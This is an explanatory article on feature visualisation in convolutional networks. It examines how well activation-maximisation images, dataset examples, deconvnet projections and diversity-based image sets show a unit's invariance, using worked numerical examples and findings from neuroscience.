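# Feature visualisation as evidence of invariance in convolutional networks, and the objection that it is subjective

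## What a unit's invariance is, and why one picture cannot show it

Feature visualisation is a group of methods for working out what a part of an artificial neural network responds to. A researcher makes or finds images that activate that part strongly, then looks at them. Most of this work is on convolutional networks, which are designed to process images, and most of the networks studied learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

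An image that strongly activates part of a network is good evidence of something that part responds to, but much poorer evidence of its invariance, meaning the changes to the image that would have left the response the same. Recognition depends on invariance, since a dog is still a dog when it moves to the other side of the photograph. Some researchers also regard interpreting such images by eye as subjective.

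### Neurons, channels and receptive fields

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across its input. At each position, the layer multiplies these numbers, or weights, by the input values underneath, adds up the products, adds a constant, and usually replaces a negative result with zero. For example, a filter with two weights, −1 and +1, subtracts the left pixel's brightness from the right pixel's at each position. If the input is a row of six pixels, 0 0 0 1 1 1, dark on the left and bright on the right, the output is 0 0 1 0 0, with the 1 where dark turns to bright.

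Each of those five numbers is the activation of one neuron. The five neurons together form a channel, also called a feature map, which consists of all the neurons that apply the same filter at different positions. A real layer has many filters and therefore many channels. For example, conv3_1 in VGG-19, a widely studied network, has 256. Each filter in the next layer takes all of these channels as input, which is how neurons in later layers come to respond to combinations of edges, and those in still later layers to fur or wheels.

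"Unit" can mean either a neuron or a channel, and the difference matters a good deal for invariance. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) write layer[x,y,z] for the neuron at position x,y in channel z, and layer[:,:,z] for the whole channel. They made most of their images for whole channels.

A neuron's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect its activation. In the first layer this is the area under the filter, and it grows with depth. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives its width for a network whose layers form a single chain. Each layer contributes its filter width minus one, multiplied by the product of the strides of all earlier layers, where the stride is the number of positions the filter moves at each step. The receptive field's width is the sum of these contributions plus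 one. Two layers with filters three pixels wide and a stride of 1 give 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 pixels. Adding a layer between them that merges pairs of neighbours with a stride of 2 increases the width to 2 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 8. The width is 212 pixels for the last feature map of VGG-16, a network similar to VGG-19, and in later networks the field usually covers the entire image. Pixels near the centre of the field affect the activation more, because more paths lead from them to the neuron.

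### Selectivity, invariance and equivariance

Neuroscientists ask the same questions about living neurons, and the definitions in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) also apply to units in a convolutional network. Selectivity refers to the image features that draw the largest response from a neuron, and invariance refers to the variations of the image that keep the response high.

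Let a(x) be a unit's activation for image x, and let T be a change to the image, such as a shift by one pixel. The unit is invariant to T if a(Tx) = a(x). Equivariance is a different property, which applies to a whole map of activations f(x). The map is equivariant to shifts if f(Tx) = T f(x), meaning that it shifts with the image.

The restriction to high responses is an important part of the definition of invariance. A neuron that only takes a weighted sum of 27 input values (a patch of three by three pixels in three colours) has 26 independent directions in which the input can change without changing the sum, and nearly all of them are uninteresting. Requiring exactly equal responses is too strict in practice, so researchers set a tolerance. Ding and colleagues accepted images that gave at least 85% of the largest response in their model of the mouse cortex. Cadena, Weis and colleagues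 (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, used 90% for units in VGG-19. These thresholds are judgements, and a different one would give a somewhat larger or smaller set of images.

If the row of pixels shifts one place to the right, it becomes 0 0 0 0 1 1, and the output changes from 0 0 1 0 0 to 0 0 0 1 0. The channel is equivariant because its pattern moved one place along with the edge. The neuron at the third position is not invariant to this shift, because its activation fell from 1 to 0.

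The equivariance follows from weight sharing, the use of one filter at every position. Weiler explains in *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance* that a shift moves a pattern out of one neuron's receptive field and into another's, and because both neurons have the same weights, the second responds just as the first did. He also proves the converse for linear layers, that any shift-equivariant linear map between feature maps must be a convolution.

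Invariance needs something more, such as pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring activations with their maximum or average. If a neuron in the next layer takes the maximum over the third and fourth positions, its activation is 1 both before and after the shift. If the edge shifts one more pixel, the activation drops to 0, so this neuron is invariant to a shift of one pixel but not two. Taking the maximum over the whole channel would give 1 wherever the edge was.

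Pooling can damage equivariance, though, because it usually discards positions as well. In an example from Zhang (2019), *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, taking the maximum over successive pairs in 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 gives 0 1 0 1. Shifting the input by one place gives 1 1 1 1, which is not a shifted copy of the first output. Taking the maximum at every position would preserve equivariance, so the damage comes from keeping only every other maximum. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) likewise treats convolution and pooling as equivariant only in layers that skip no positions, and ignores effects at the edge of the image.

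So the common claim that convolutional networks are invariant to shifts by design is wrong, or at least much too strong. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, tested it on seven networks. They trained each one to recognise items 50 pixels wide at a single place on a 224-pixel canvas, then moved the same items around the canvas. Most of the networks that started from random weights did well only near the trained place, and two, AlexNet and VGG16, scored at chance across the whole canvas. Only DenseNet-121 had a fair degree of built-in invariance. Pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy at new places in every case. Biscione and Bowers suspected that this was because ImageNet training crops photographs at random and so shows the network objects in many positions. In a further experiment, training on simpler items scattered over the canvas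 often had the same effect.

Architecture still matters. VGG16 reached 98% without pretraining when it was given a final step that averages each channel over all positions. ResNet-50 has this step as standard but still failed, and the researchers could not explain why.

Those results concern a network's final output, which could be stable even if few of the network's individual neurons were. Cadena and colleagues provide more direct evidence about single neurons. They compared VGG-19 with a copy that had the same architecture but random weights, and found that units in the copy were substantially less invariant. Pooling and weight sharing were identical in both, so training must account for the difference.

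### Two cells with the same preferred image

The standard illustration of invariance in a single neuron comes from a study older than convolutional networks, Hubel and Wiesel's *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962). They recorded from 303 cells in anaesthetised cats while shining patterns of light on a screen. They classed 233 cells as simple. Using a small spot of light, they could map where in a simple cell's field light raised or lowered its firing, and from the map they could usually predict, at least roughly, how the cell would respond to other shapes. This method did not work for the other 70 cells, which they called complex. One complex cell did not respond to round spots of any size. By trial and error they found that it responded to a horizontal slit of light, and that the slit's exact position within a field three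 degrees across was not critical.

Later models describe both kinds of cell by their response to a Gabor patch, a small set of light and dark stripes that fade out towards the edge. The phase of the patch is the position of the stripes within one cycle of light and dark: at 90° they have moved by a quarter of a cycle, and at 180° light and dark have changed places. A simple cell behaves roughly like one filter followed by a cut-off at zero, which is also how a neuron in the first layer of a convolutional network works. If its filter matches stripes of phase 0°, then its response to a patch of phase φ, scaled so that the largest is 1, is

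max(0, cos φ).

That gives 1 at 0°, 0.5 at 60° and 0 at 90°. The cell is selective for phase.

The usual model of a complex cell is the energy model, which Adelson and Bergen (1985) developed to explain how the visual system detects motion. It uses two filters with the same orientation and stripe width, a quarter of a cycle apart. Stripes of any phase are a mixture of the two patterns, because cos(kx − φ) = cos φ · cos kx + sin φ · sin kx, where x is the position across the stripes and k sets their width. One filter therefore gives cos φ and the other gives sin φ. The model squares both outputs and adds them:

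cos²φ + sin²φ = 1.

At 60° the two terms are 0.25 and 0.75, and at 90° they are 0 and 1. Their sum is always 1, so the cell's response doesn't depend on phase, though it still depends on orientation and stripe width.

Activation maximisation changes an image step by step to raise a chosen unit's activation. For the simple cell it produces a Gabor patch of phase 0°, and for the complex cell it produces a Gabor patch of whatever phase the search happened to reach. As Cadena and colleagues point out, the two images look the same, and neither shows the property that distinguishes the cells.

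If a unit fits the energy model perfectly, it responds equally well to every phase, so searches from different random starting images can end at different phases, and a few repetitions would reveal the invariance. But the energy model is an idealisation. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* (Lian, Almasi and colleagues, 2021) notes that only some of the complex cells in recent recordings fit it, and that many in the cat respond quite differently to different phases. Ding and colleagues found much the same in mice. They scored 10,228 neurons by how much their strongly activating images differed, and the scores formed a continuous spread between those of simulated simple cells and simulated complex cells.

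Hubel and Wiesel's own proposal leaves room for such variation. They suggested that a complex cell collects the outputs of many simple cells with the same orientation and slightly different positions, so that an edge anywhere in the field excites some of them. Lian and colleagues show that the energy model amounts to a tidy version of this, with four simple cells whose phases are evenly spaced. Suppose the four connections are slightly unequal, with weights of 1 for the cell at 0°, 0.9 for those at 90° and 270°, and 0.8 for the one at 180°, and that each simple cell's output is squared before the sum. (The weights are invented for illustration.) The responses are then:

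| Phase of the stripes | Simple cell | Energy model | Unequal pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

The cell with unequal pooling has a single best phase, 0°, although its response never falls below 80% of the maximum. A search that only increases the response will still move towards that phase, so repeating it from new starting images helps little. When Cadena and colleagues simulated a cell of this kind, four of six searches ended at the same best image. This cell differs from a simple cell in how far its response drops away from the peak, which an image of the peak cannot show. Cadena and colleagues concluded that the *set* of images that strongly activate a unit reveals more about its function than the single best image does. Finding that set requires a search that rewards differences between the images.

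Choosing a whole channel as the target also hides the difference. Suppose a channel consists entirely of simple cells, one at each position. When the stripes shift, each neuron's response changes, but the channel's average stays about the same because the stripes are now at the best phase for some other neuron. The channel is then invariant to shifts even though none of its neurons is. An image made for an entire channel therefore cannot show whether the individual neurons are invariant to phase, which is why Cadena and colleagues studied one neuron at a time.

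### The set of images and the description of it

Suppose a researcher finds the full set of images for the cell with unequal pooling, which is vertical stripes of a certain width at every phase. All of these images keep the response at 0.8 or higher, and anyone with the model can check this by running them through it. The researcher then looks at six of them and writes down "vertical stripes, wherever they fall". This description generalises from six pictures to all the others, and it can be wrong even if all six belong to the set. For instance, it leaves out the width of the stripes, so it wrongly includes stripes far too broad to produce a strong response.

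Hubel and Wiesel saw this difficulty in their complex cells. Small spots had failed to characterise them, so Hubel and Wiesel had to describe each cell by the shapes that drove it best, and warned that this risked "over- or under-estimating the complexity of the most effective stimuli".

Finding the images that leave a unit's response about the same is a separate problem from looking at some of them and correctly describing the rest. A better search can find those images without making anyone a better judge of them. To test a description, someone has to use it to predict the unit's response to images they have not seen.

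## Pictures of what excites a unit most

A picture of what a unit responds to can be a photograph that activates it strongly, or an image that a computer has optimised to do so. A photograph is realistic but contains many things the unit ignores. An optimised image leaves out most of those, but some of what it contains comes from the optimisation method and is not evidence about the unit.

### The strongest real images

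The simplest method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that give the unit its highest activations. Researchers call these dataset examples. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) described the difficulties with them in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. It is unclear how many to keep or how to combine them into one description. Often only part of each image activates the unit, and that part is hard to find by looking.

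Dataset examples are well suited to studying invariance because they are several different images that all activate the unit. Researchers can also look at photographs that activate it only moderately, as Olah and colleagues note in *Feature Visualization*. But the examples can only be as varied as the dataset. If it contains no upside-down cars, they cannot show whether a car detector would respond to one.

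Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the neural code speak*, used dataset examples on a large scale. They worked with "digital twins", networks trained to predict the responses of individual neurons in two visual areas of the macaque brain, V1 and V4. They ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twins and, for each neuron, kept the 15 with the strongest predicted responses and the 15 with the weakest. A language model then described what the neuron responded to, an image generator drew new images from the description, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them. For 96.1% of the V4 neurons, the predicted response to the new images was above the 95th percentile of the neuron's responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for randomly drawn photographs.

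This is a good test of a description because the new images were not used to write it. It does not test invariance to position, size or orientation, because Lad and colleagues moved, scaled and rotated the images to suit each neuron. A neuron that responds only at one position, size and orientation could still pass.

### Projecting an activation back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, found a way to show which part of a photograph a unit had responded to. They attached a second network, a "deconvnet", which runs the operations of the first one backwards. It starts from a single activation, with all others in that layer set to zero, and repeats three steps for each layer on the way down to the pixels:

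1. Unpooling puts each value back in the position that the maximum came from. The first network recorded these positions, called switches, when it processed the photograph.
2. Rectification replaces negative values with zero.
3. Filtering applies the layer's own filters in transposed form, so that each activation adds a copy of its filter's pattern to the layer below.

In the earlier example, the filter −1, +1 turns the row of pixels 0 0 0 1 1 1 into 0 0 1 0 0. A neuron that takes the maximum over the third and fourth positions then has an activation of 1. Unpooling puts this 1 back in the third position, and the transposed filter turns it into 0 0 −1 1 0 0, which is an edge without the uniform areas around it. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the activation is still 1, but the switch now points to the fourth position and the projection becomes 0 0 0 −1 1 0. The activation doesn't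 record which of the two positions the edge was in, so that information comes from the switches, and therefore from the photograph.

Zeiler and Fergus applied this to an eight-layer network trained on ImageNet. For each channel they projected the nine strongest activations separately, and they read the variety among the nine as showing the channel's "invariance to input deformations". They saw corners and combinations of edges and colours in layer 2, textures such as mesh in layer 3, and dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4. In layer 5 they saw whole objects, including dogs in quite different poses. They concluded that invariance increases with depth. The nine photographs for one channel in layer 5 seemed to have little in common until the projections highlighted the grass in the background.

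They also checked whether the projections showed the part of the image that excited the channel. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the activity of the layer 5 channel that responded most strongly to that photograph. Its activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the projection.

Zeiler and Fergus criticised activation maximisation for giving no information about invariance. Their nine pictures are better evidence of invariance than one, but weaker evidence than they seem. They chose the nine by rank, so the ninth activation could be well below the first. The photographs differ in breed, pose and lighting all at once, and none of them shows how far a dog can turn its head before the response drops. The evidence is especially weak for invariance to position. The nine activations can come from neurons at nine different places in the channel, each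 shown with its own patch of the photograph, so a channel whose neurons each respond at only one place would produce the same display.

Zeiler and Fergus also measured invariance more directly. They shifted five photographs vertically, scaled them and rotated them, each by increasing amounts, and plotted how far the activations of a whole layer moved from their original values. Small changes had a large effect in layer 1 and a much smaller one in layer 7, near the output. In layer 7, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the shift or scaling. The probability of the correct label was stable under shifts and scaling but generally not under rotation, except for objects with rotational symmetry.

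Part of the difference between the layers is just equivariance. When an edge moves by one pixel and a channel's output changes from 0 0 1 0 0 to 0 0 0 1 0, the distance between the two lists is about 1.4, even though the pattern has only shifted. Layer 7 has no map of positions, so a pattern can't shift there. The curves also describe whole layers and cover only five photographs, so they don't show which units were invariant.

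### Activation maximisation

Erhan and colleagues, who introduced activation maximisation, saw no reason to restrict the search to existing images. They started from random pixels and looked for

x* = argmax f(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where f(x) is the unit's activation for image x, and argmax means the image that makes it highest. ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number. Without this constraint, simply increasing the contrast would raise many units' activations without limit. For a unit that takes a weighted sum of the pixels, the answer is the filter itself, scaled to size ρ. With the filter −1, +1 and ρ = 1, it is a pixel of −0.71 followed by one of 0.71.

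Units in later layers have no such formula, so Erhan and colleagues searched for the image step by step. They computed the gradient, which gives how fast the activation rises as each pixel value increases. They moved the image a small step in that direction, rescaled its pixel values to match the average magnitude of the training images, and repeated this until the activation had almost stopped rising.

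Their networks were small, not convolutional, and trained on handwritten digits or on 12-pixel-wide patches of photographs. They ran the search from nine random starting images for each unit. To their surprise, most of the searches ended at roughly the same pattern, with similar activations, and they suggested that the response has a single peak. Even if it does, the peak could be broad, as it is for the invented cell with unequal pooling. With patches 20 pixels wide, the searches no longer ended at the same pattern.

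Most later versions add a penalty to the objective. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, give the general form:

x* = argmax [f(x) − λR(x)].

R(x) is the regulariser, which is larger for images that look less natural, and λ sets how much it counts. Each step of the search changes the image by

x ← x + η · ∂[f(x) − λR(x)]/∂x,

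where η is the step size. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

Suppose the image has only two pixels, the unit computes f = x₂ − x₁, and R is the sum of the squared pixel values. If λ and η are both 0.5 and the image starts at (0, 0), it becomes (−0.5, 0.5), then (−0.75, 0.75), then (−0.875, 0.875), and approaches (−1, 1). Without the penalty, each step would add another (−0.5, 0.5) forever.

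The target f can be one neuron, the average of a channel, or the network's output for a class. For classes, Olah and colleagues maximised the score the network computes before converting scores to probabilities, because the easiest way to raise one class's probability is often to make the other classes unlikely.

The main argument given for optimising images is that it separates what causes an activation from what only accompanies the cause. If a unit detects animal faces, the dataset images that excite it most will often contain grass, because animals often stand on grass. A search that starts from noise should add grass only if grass raises the activation, so the optimised image is better evidence of what causes the activation than a photograph is.

 

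The argument is limited because nothing in the objective discourages irrelevant features, and these do appear in optimised images of units inside a network (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025, *VITAL*). It also weakens as the regulariser gets stronger, because a regulariser that makes images look like photographs can put the grass back into the image.

### Noise and the ways to suppress it

If the only constraint is a limit on contrast, the search usually ends in noise that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. This happens partly because a colour image 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 values, and the search can change each one slightly in whichever direction increases the activation. Together, thousands of tiny changes can activate the unit more than a visible shape would. Olah and colleagues add that pooling and strides greater than 1 create checkerboard patterns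 in the gradient, but they say that the noise is not fully understood.

The noise also strongly activates the unit, but researchers exclude it because it doesn't occur in ordinary photographs. Any invariance they report therefore holds only among the images their regulariser allows.

Frequency penalties reduce fine detail directly, either by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image at every step. They also weaken real edges. In the two-pixel example, adding a penalty of 0.5 times the squared difference between the pixels shrinks the result from (−1, 1) to (−⅓, ⅓), even though the unit detects edges.

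Random transformations shift, rotate or scale the image slightly before each step. The search then maximises the average activation over these versions, so noise that excites the unit only at one exact alignment loses its advantage.

A Fourier parameterisation describes the image as a sum of waves and adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. Coarse waves are much stronger than fine ones in photographs, and the method rescales the waves so that the search changes coarse structure more readily. Fine detail can still build up if the gradient consistently points towards it. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether this only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images.

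Learned image models constrain the search most strongly. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, describes a search that uses a generator network trained to produce realistic images. The results look almost real, but it is hard to tell which parts come from the unit and which from the generator.

Olah and colleagues combined a Fourier parameterisation with random transformations and ran 2,560 steps for each image. At every step they padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotated it by up to 5° either way, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, and cropped off the padding.

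### How the procedure affects apparent invariance

Random transformations favour images that still excite the unit after small shifts, whether or not the unit tolerates shifts in general. For example, a hypothetical neuron might respond equally well to fine stripes that repeat every 8 pixels and coarse stripes that repeat every 128, with both responses depending on phase as max(0, cos φ). If the procedure randomly shifts the image by up to 16 pixels either way, the shifts cover several whole cycles of the fine stripes, and the average response is 0.32. They cover only an eighth of a cycle of the coarse stripes in each direction, and the average response is 0.90, so the search will produce coarse stripes.

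When tested with this picture, the neuron seems fairly tolerant of shifts, since it keeps 71% of its response after a shift of 16 pixels. With fine stripes, a shift of 2 pixels would have reduced the response to zero. Nothing in the picture shows that the neuron also responds to fine stripes.

The channel objective instead averages the activations at all positions, so repeating the pattern across the image raises the average. With the filter −1, +1 and a row of six pixels, each between 0 and 1, the single edge 0 0 0 1 1 1 gives a channel average of 0.2. The highest possible average is 0.6, from the row 0 1 0 1 0 1, so the picture for this edge detector is a row of stripes. As with the channel of simple cells, the picture doesn't show how sensitive each neuron is to position.

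Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, made images to maximise the activation of channels in several networks. They found repeated, tile-like patterns in the middle and deep layers of MobileNet, a small convolutional network. They suggested that the tiling may contribute to invariance to pose and scale, but did not test this. However, an objective that sums over positions would produce tiling even if no neuron were invariant to pose or scale.

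### Images for newer networks

The settings that worked for Olah and colleagues in 2017 work poorly on many later networks. Fel and colleagues made images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and passes information among them. The images contained far more fine detail than photographs do.

Their solution, magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), fixes the magnitude, or strength, of each wave in an image at its average over ImageNet. The search can change only the phases, which determine where the waves' crests fall. People recognise objects mainly from phase, so the search still has plenty of freedom to draw recognisable things. MACO needs no λ and makes only two random changes at each step, adding noise and taking a crop that keeps about a quarter of the image on average.

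In an experiment with 174 people, those who had seen MACO images were better at predicting which of two partly covered photographs would activate a class output more. Images made with the method of Olah and colleagues gave no significant advantage over no images. Fel and colleagues still caution that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well, and they cite evidence that dataset examples help people more than optimised images do.

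MACO also affects what the pictures can show about invariance. It gives every unit's picture the same mixture of coarse and fine waves, so the picture is a poor guide to whether a unit responds only to stripes of one width. The crops also change the image much more than a shift of 16 pixels does. They favour images in which almost any quarter, once enlarged, activates the unit, which probably encourages repetition.

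Fel and colleagues measured how much the constraints lower the score. For one vision transformer, the Fourier method reached an average class score of 3.2 with random transformations and 12.4 without them. MACO's score rose from 5.1 to 11.7 when they removed its crops, noise and final masking step. The published pictures are therefore the best that the constraints permit, and they are far from the images that excite a unit most.

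Görgün and colleagues regard repeated patterns as a fault of maximisation itself. Their method, VITAL, generates an image whose activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those of real images that activate the unit. This penalises an excess of high activations, which discourages repetition. They also weight each activation by its relevance to the unit, to keep out background such as grass. When they gave the class images back to ResNet-50, it assigned 99.9% of VITAL's to the intended class, compared with 29% of MACO's. In a study, 58 people also rated VITAL's images higher for how well they matched a class name or a unit's dataset examples.

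However, VITAL again depends on dataset examples, which have limited variety. It also sorts the activations in each channel before comparing them, which discards their positions. Its images are therefore weak evidence about whether a unit is sensitive to how the parts of an object are arranged, and Görgün and colleagues report that complex spatial arrangements remain difficult.

### Sparse autoencoders and models of the brain

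Many researchers now apply these methods to the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of to single channels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing, whereas a channel may respond to several unrelated things. The objective is the same, with the feature's activation as f(x). *ADAPT* (2026) applies it to language models, to find a text instead of an image.

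Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained a sparse autoencoder on ResNet-18 and optimised an image to maximise one of its features, using frequency penalties and random transformations. Round shapes emerged from the noise and then took on the texture of a golf ball. The autoencoder's input was each channel's average over all positions, so the picture could not have shown any sensitivity to position.

Whether the autoencoder improves the pictures depends on the network. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO to draw the units that contributed most to a network's decision about a photograph, then checked whether the network gave the drawing the same label as the photograph. For a vision transformer, the share of drawings with matching labels rose from 11% to 99% when they drew autoencoder features instead of the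 original units. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, it fell from 92% to 83%.

Dataset examples of such features also need careful interpretation. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found that the patch where a vision transformer feature is most active often does not cause the activation, because each patch carries information from the rest of the image. One feature seemed to detect open mouths but also required eyes and a nose.

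Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, applied activation maximisation to a convolutional network trained on microscope images of neurons grown from the cells of healthy people and people with Parkinson's disease. They used the resulting pictures to support their interpretation of autoencoder features, for example as clusters of mitochondria and lysosomes around the nucleus, judging the match by eye.

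In neuroscience, researchers optimise images for a model of the brain and can then test the images on real brains. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, used activations from Inception V3, a convolutional network, to predict brain-scan responses at individual points in the human visual cortex. Because their model preserved position within each channel, the images for points in V2, an early visual area, show high-contrast patches in the part of the visual field where those points were already known to respond. The images for points in face-selective areas show eyes and mouths.

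*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) notes that such pictures are only as good as the model's predictions. Shinkle and Lescroart therefore tested theirs in the scanner, showing two people images made for five brain regions. In each person, four of the five regions responded more strongly to their own images than to those made for other regions, although the difference was statistically significant in only three regions for one person and one for the other. When they showed images based on one group of four people to four others, the difference was significant in three regions.

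## Sets of different pictures that excite the same unit

Repeating activation maximisation from new random starting images often gives much the same picture, so researchers who want varied pictures have to steer the search towards them. Early attempts restricted which parts of the network the search could use, or gave it different starting images. Later attempts added a term to the objective that rewards differences between the pictures.

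### Kinds of image within a class

In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) studied how a network represents the variety within a single class, such as different-looking photographs of pool tables. Their network had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. They recorded the second-to-last layer's activations for many images of one class and grouped them into clusters, which they called styles. Each style has its own set of active neurons, meaning those with non-zero output. They then optimised an image for the class output, letting the gradient pass only through one style's active neurons. The resulting pictures for a class differed in scale, angle, colour or content.

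Using such a list switches off part of the network, so each picture is made for an altered network and may excite the class output less in the original one.

They used a similar method to restrict the search to parts of the last feature map. For the terrier class, every part of the map produced a dog's head. For the monastery class, the top produced domes, the middle windows and the bottom doors. This suggests that the monastery output depends much more than the terrier output on where things are in the photograph.

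Another of their results is more direct evidence of invariance, because they compared activations. They shuffled the red, green and blue values of a photograph, then adjusted the image until it reproduced the original's activations in the last pooling layer. Six images made this way had completely different colours, but their activations differed from the original's by less than 1%.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, left the network intact and changed the starting image. They call each kind of image that a unit responds to a facet, and they looked for facets in a variant of AlexNet as follows:

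1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class through the network and record the 4,096 activations of the last hidden layer for each.
2. Reduce each list of activations to two numbers and sort the photographs into ten clusters.
3. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
4. Run activation maximisation ten times, starting once from each blurred average.

The pictures for the bell pepper output included a single red pepper, several red peppers, some yellow ones, and green ones on the plant. Those for the cinema output showed rows of seats inside, and the front of the building by day and by night.

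For each hidden unit, Nguyen and colleagues started from the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated it most. They saw no clear facets in the first two layers. From the third layer on, the pictures for a unit differed slightly in rotation, pose and colour, and in later layers they differed in the number and kind of objects. This agrees with the usual view that invariance increases with depth, but Nguyen and colleagues judged the differences by eye.

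The method can exaggerate the variety of pictures that excite a unit, because some of the starting image survives. For example, a few of the pictures made for the grocery store output activated the output for custard apples or figs even more strongly, since many grocery store photographs show rows of fruit. The procedure also does not keep the activations of the ten pictures equal. It can understate variety too, because the number ten is set by hand and ten pictures appear whether the unit has two facets or thirty. Nguyen and colleagues describe finding the true number of facets as an open problem.

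Searching for pictures that excite a unit can hide their variety. For one hidden neuron, searches that started from a white photocopier and from a truck both ended at a yellow dog. Cadena and colleagues argue that methods of this kind underestimate the variety even in fairly early layers, because the objective doesn't reward it.

### A reward for difference

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised several images at once and added a diversity term to the objective, which is higher when the images differ more from one another. To compare images they borrowed the Gram matrix from style transfer, a technique for redrawing one picture in the style of another. The matrix records which channels of a layer are active together:

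G_ij = Σ a_i(x,y) · a_j(x,y),

where a_i(x,y) is the activation of channel i at position x,y, and the sum runs over all positions. They treated each matrix as a list of numbers and computed the cosine similarity of every pair of images. This means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the length of each list (the square root of the sum of its squares). The diversity term is the sum of all these similarities with a minus sign in front.

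Suppose a layer has one channel for vertical edges and one for horizontal edges, with three positions each. The last column of this table compares each image with the one in the first row:

| Image | Vertical channel | Horizontal channel | Gram matrix, as a list | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge on the left | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Vertical edge on the right | 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
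| Vertical edge on the left, horizontal edge on the right | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.71 |
| Both edges on the left | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 |
| Horizontal edge in the middle | 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Moving an edge doesn't change the Gram matrix, because its entries are sums over positions. The diversity term therefore rewards different mixtures of features but not shifts of the same pattern, so the sets it produces provide little evidence about invariance to position.

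Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert applied the diversity term to GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For one channel in a middle layer, the image optimised without the term contained eyes and only downward curves, which suggested that the channel responded to the top of a dog's head. With the term, some of the images had no eyes and one had upward curves. They concluded that the channel responds mostly to the texture of fur. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. For a channel in a later layer, the images optimised with the term showed several kinds of ball.

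They also warn that the pressure to differ can add unrelated things to an image, such as eyes, and can make the images differ in unnatural ways. In the pictures for the ball channel, for instance, footballs are not clearly separate from golf balls or tennis balls. They say they do not yet understand the benefits of different diversity terms very well.

These artefacts weaken the fur reading less than one might expect. If an image without eyes excites the channel strongly, the channel doesn't need eyes, whatever else the diversity term has added to the image. An image with eyes is much weaker evidence, because the eyes may be there only to make it different. But the objective doesn't guarantee that the eyeless image excites the channel strongly. It adds activation and diversity together, so greater diversity can offset weaker activation.

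### One thing in many forms, or several things

For another channel in GoogLeNet, number 55 in layer mixed4e, the varied images show cats, foxes and car bodies. Most researchers would call this unit polysemantic, meaning that it responds strongly to several unrelated things, and would speak of invariance only when the images show different forms of one thing. If invariance instead covers every change that leaves a unit's activation the same, then this channel is invariant to replacing a cat with a car.

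Olah, Cammarata and colleagues return to this channel in *Zoom In* (2020) and describe it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They reject the idea that it detects a subtle feature shared by cats and cars, because the optimised images contain cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They use "multifaceted" for any unit that responds to several different cases, and "polysemantic" only when the cases are unrelated.

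The two kinds are harder to separate in the network's connections. Olah and colleagues traced how GoogLeNet builds a detector of dog heads in any pose. Over three layers, it keeps separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, which inhibit each other, and then combines them in channels that respond to both. They call this "unioning over cases", and were somewhat surprised by it, since a channel that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would also have been invariant. They also found a similar combination of unlike things. One layer has a channel that detects cars from windows above wheels, and the next layer spreads this information over several channels that mainly detect dogs. They suggest that this saves channels and does little harm as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

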